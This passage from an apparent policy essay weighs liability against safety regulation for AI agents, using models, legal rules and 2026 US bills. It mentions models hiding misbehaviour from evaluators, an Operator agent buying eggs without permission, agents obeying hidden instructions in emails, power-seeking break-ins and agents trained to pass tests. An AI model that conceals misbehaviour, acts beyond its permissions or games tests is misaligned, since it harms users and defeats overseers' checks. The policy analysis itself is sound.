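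The upper limit depends on how accurate the evaluators are. If they made half as many mistakes, the limit would disappear, and compliance would be the better choice even at the maximum penalty. But if pretending cost 0.11 instead of 0.15, no penalty would work. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it.

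In the model, evaluators never catch a display agent. If they caught 10% of them, the same rate at which they wrongly penalise compliant agents, compliance would beat the alternatives at every penalty above 0.123. The case against heavy penalties therefore depends on poor detection. The model also applies the penalty to the agents' copying instead of to a company's profits, and it leaves out the companies that do the copying. Lo and Zhao present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, so 0.556 does not indicate how large a fine should be.

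### Careless users, poor firms and missing agents

A user who expects full compensation has less reason to keep backups or limit an agent's permissions. Suppose backups cost $10,000 a year and reduce expected losses by $30,000 a year. A user has a financial reason to buy them only when bearing more than a third of the loss. If the deployer's break-even share is 20% and each bears half the loss, the deployer chooses the careful agent and the user buys the backups.

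US courts already reduce a careless victim's damages, but the rules vary by state. By Haykel's count in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a user who was half to blame for a $1 million loss would recover $500,000 in 35 states, and nothing in 14 others and the District of Columbia. Haykel worries that developers could use these rules to escape liability. For example, one reporter logged OpenAI's Operator agent into a grocery account, and it spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. If the sum had been large, OpenAI could have argued that the reporter was partly to blame for giving the agent access to the account. Like Herbosch, Haykel would put more of the burden on developers.

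Heavy liability can also push work towards firms that can't pay damages. When the United States removed most limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back shipments to the country in vessels they owned or managed. A wealthy hospital group might stop running its own billing agent and hire a start-up worth $5 million, which would choose agent B however large its liability. Making the hospital group liable for its contractor's failures, or requiring the start-up to carry insurance, would remove this way around liability.

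Some deployers would withdraw. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) note that courts make mistakes, so even a safe firm faces unpredictable lawsuits and may stay out of the market. They argue that when an activity benefits society more than it benefits the firm, meeting a safety standard should reduce the firm's liability, and sometimes remove it.

Mishandled crises fit that description well, because damages can lead a deployer to choose an agent that ends the chat even when one that keeps talking would save more lives. Reducing the damages for agents that clinicians had tested and approved might save lives, if the test measured what happens to people and not only whether the agent's replies sound right.

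### Safety rules where damages fail

Lawmakers can also tell firms directly what to do. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a journal in 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points. Liability works well when firms know more about their risks than regulators do. Safety rules work better when firms can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. The fourth point is administrative cost, since inspections cost money all the time and lawsuits only when something has gone wrong.

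Liability works better for security breaches than for the other failures. The payroll company knows which data its agent can reach, its clients notice missed pay runs, and many losses are small enough for the company to pay. Liability works less well when the victims are the clients' employees, who rarely sue, or when a leak is very large.

The case for rules is stronger when an agent mishandles a crisis, even if the deployer is rich. In the central estimate, only one family in five sues, and only one in 25 is paid. A regulator can also ask clinicians how an agent should respond, so it can know at least as much as the deployer.

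Power-seeking is the hardest failure to assign to either liability or regulation. Liability is weak because victims often can't trace a contained break-in and no firm could pay for a catastrophe. But regulators also know little about which agents would seek power, and a rule based on the wrong test could give false confidence. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator's ignorance limits regulation and unpaid damages limit liability.

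Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly, in reply to three scholars who had described it as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. This argument is most persuasive when victims can trace the harm and firms can pay for it, which excludes most crises and every catastrophe.

### Testing agents in the rare situation

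A rule that requires testing can change a deployer's choice of agent without changing its share of the losses. Suppose a regulator bars any billing agent that obeys hidden instructions in more than 15% of test emails. Agent A obeys them in 10% of the emails and passes, while B obeys them in 30% and fails. The company gives up the extra $200,000 a year that B would have earned, and society avoids $1 million a year in expected losses, even if the company's share of those losses is zero.

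A charge for failed tests would also work. If the regulator sends 100 test emails a year to a copy of the company's system and charges $15,000 for each one the agent obeys, A costs about $150,000 a year and B about $450,000, so the company chooses A. A start-up worth $5 million could pay these charges, whereas liability alone would sway only a company with more than $100 million. The company would also see the difference between the agents every year rather than once in several centuries.

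Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give another reason to make such tests routine. In their model, people copy whichever agents the environment rewards. An environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always put the task first. If one round in five instead rewards following a rule, a population of only these agents dies out in the first such round. Real deployers are more forgiving, since an agent that fails one test usually survives.

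Security breaches are the easiest failures to test for. Testers can also stage crises, but even clinicians often disagree about which responses are good, so some good agents would fail and some bad ones would pass. Tests for power-seeking can themselves cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Developers can also train an agent to pass the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing it.

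Brennan and colleagues find that when one violation could end a deployment, a hard prohibition can work better than letting the agent weigh its goals, though a mistaken prohibition does serious harm. The billing company could block its agent from sending records to any new address. Both agents would then be almost equally safe against that attack, so B would be the right choice. However, some legitimate requests would have to wait for a human.

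### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The three strongest proposals apply to frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version they introduced in July would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's November outline would keep state laws that give people more protection. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because technology moves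 faster than fixed rules.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help the third parties in a power-seeking incident. But as long as developers' contracts make deployers cover third-party claims, a developer could pass much of the cost on to a deployer such as the freight company.

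Approval rules determine which models reach the market, but not which approved model the billing company picks or what it lets the agent do. Two other proposals deal with liability more directly. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Developers could face strict liability and could not use contract terms to limit it unreasonably. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Hawley argues that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and should be able to sue an AI company too, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Marsha Blackburn's draft from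 March 2026 has similar rules and would let victims claim the whole loss from either the developer or the deployer if both contributed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

### The case for limiting developers' liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their systems, as long as the developers publish detailed information about those systems and don't act recklessly. Lummis's office told reporters that professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make", according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. The office also argued that the bill protects innovation and that disclosure lets professionals choose their tools well.

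California's SB 813 proposed giving developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage if they passed an audit by a private body licensed by the state. Companies that don't fear lawsuits may be more open about their safety work, which would help everyone spot problems sooner.

Haykel objects that the private auditors might compete for clients by being lenient, and that the least careful developers could stay out of a voluntary scheme. Haykel also doubts that the science is mature enough to justify immunity, since Operator bought the eggs despite safeguards meant to prevent it.

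The RISE Act would shift part of the loss from the developer to the professional. That could work for faults a doctor can recognise from published documents or daily use. It would do little about a rare failure inside the model, because the doctor can't see it and the developer would have less reason to look for it. The developer's immunity would be easier to defend if the developer had to pass staged tests of rare situations to get it, and lost it for hiding a failure.
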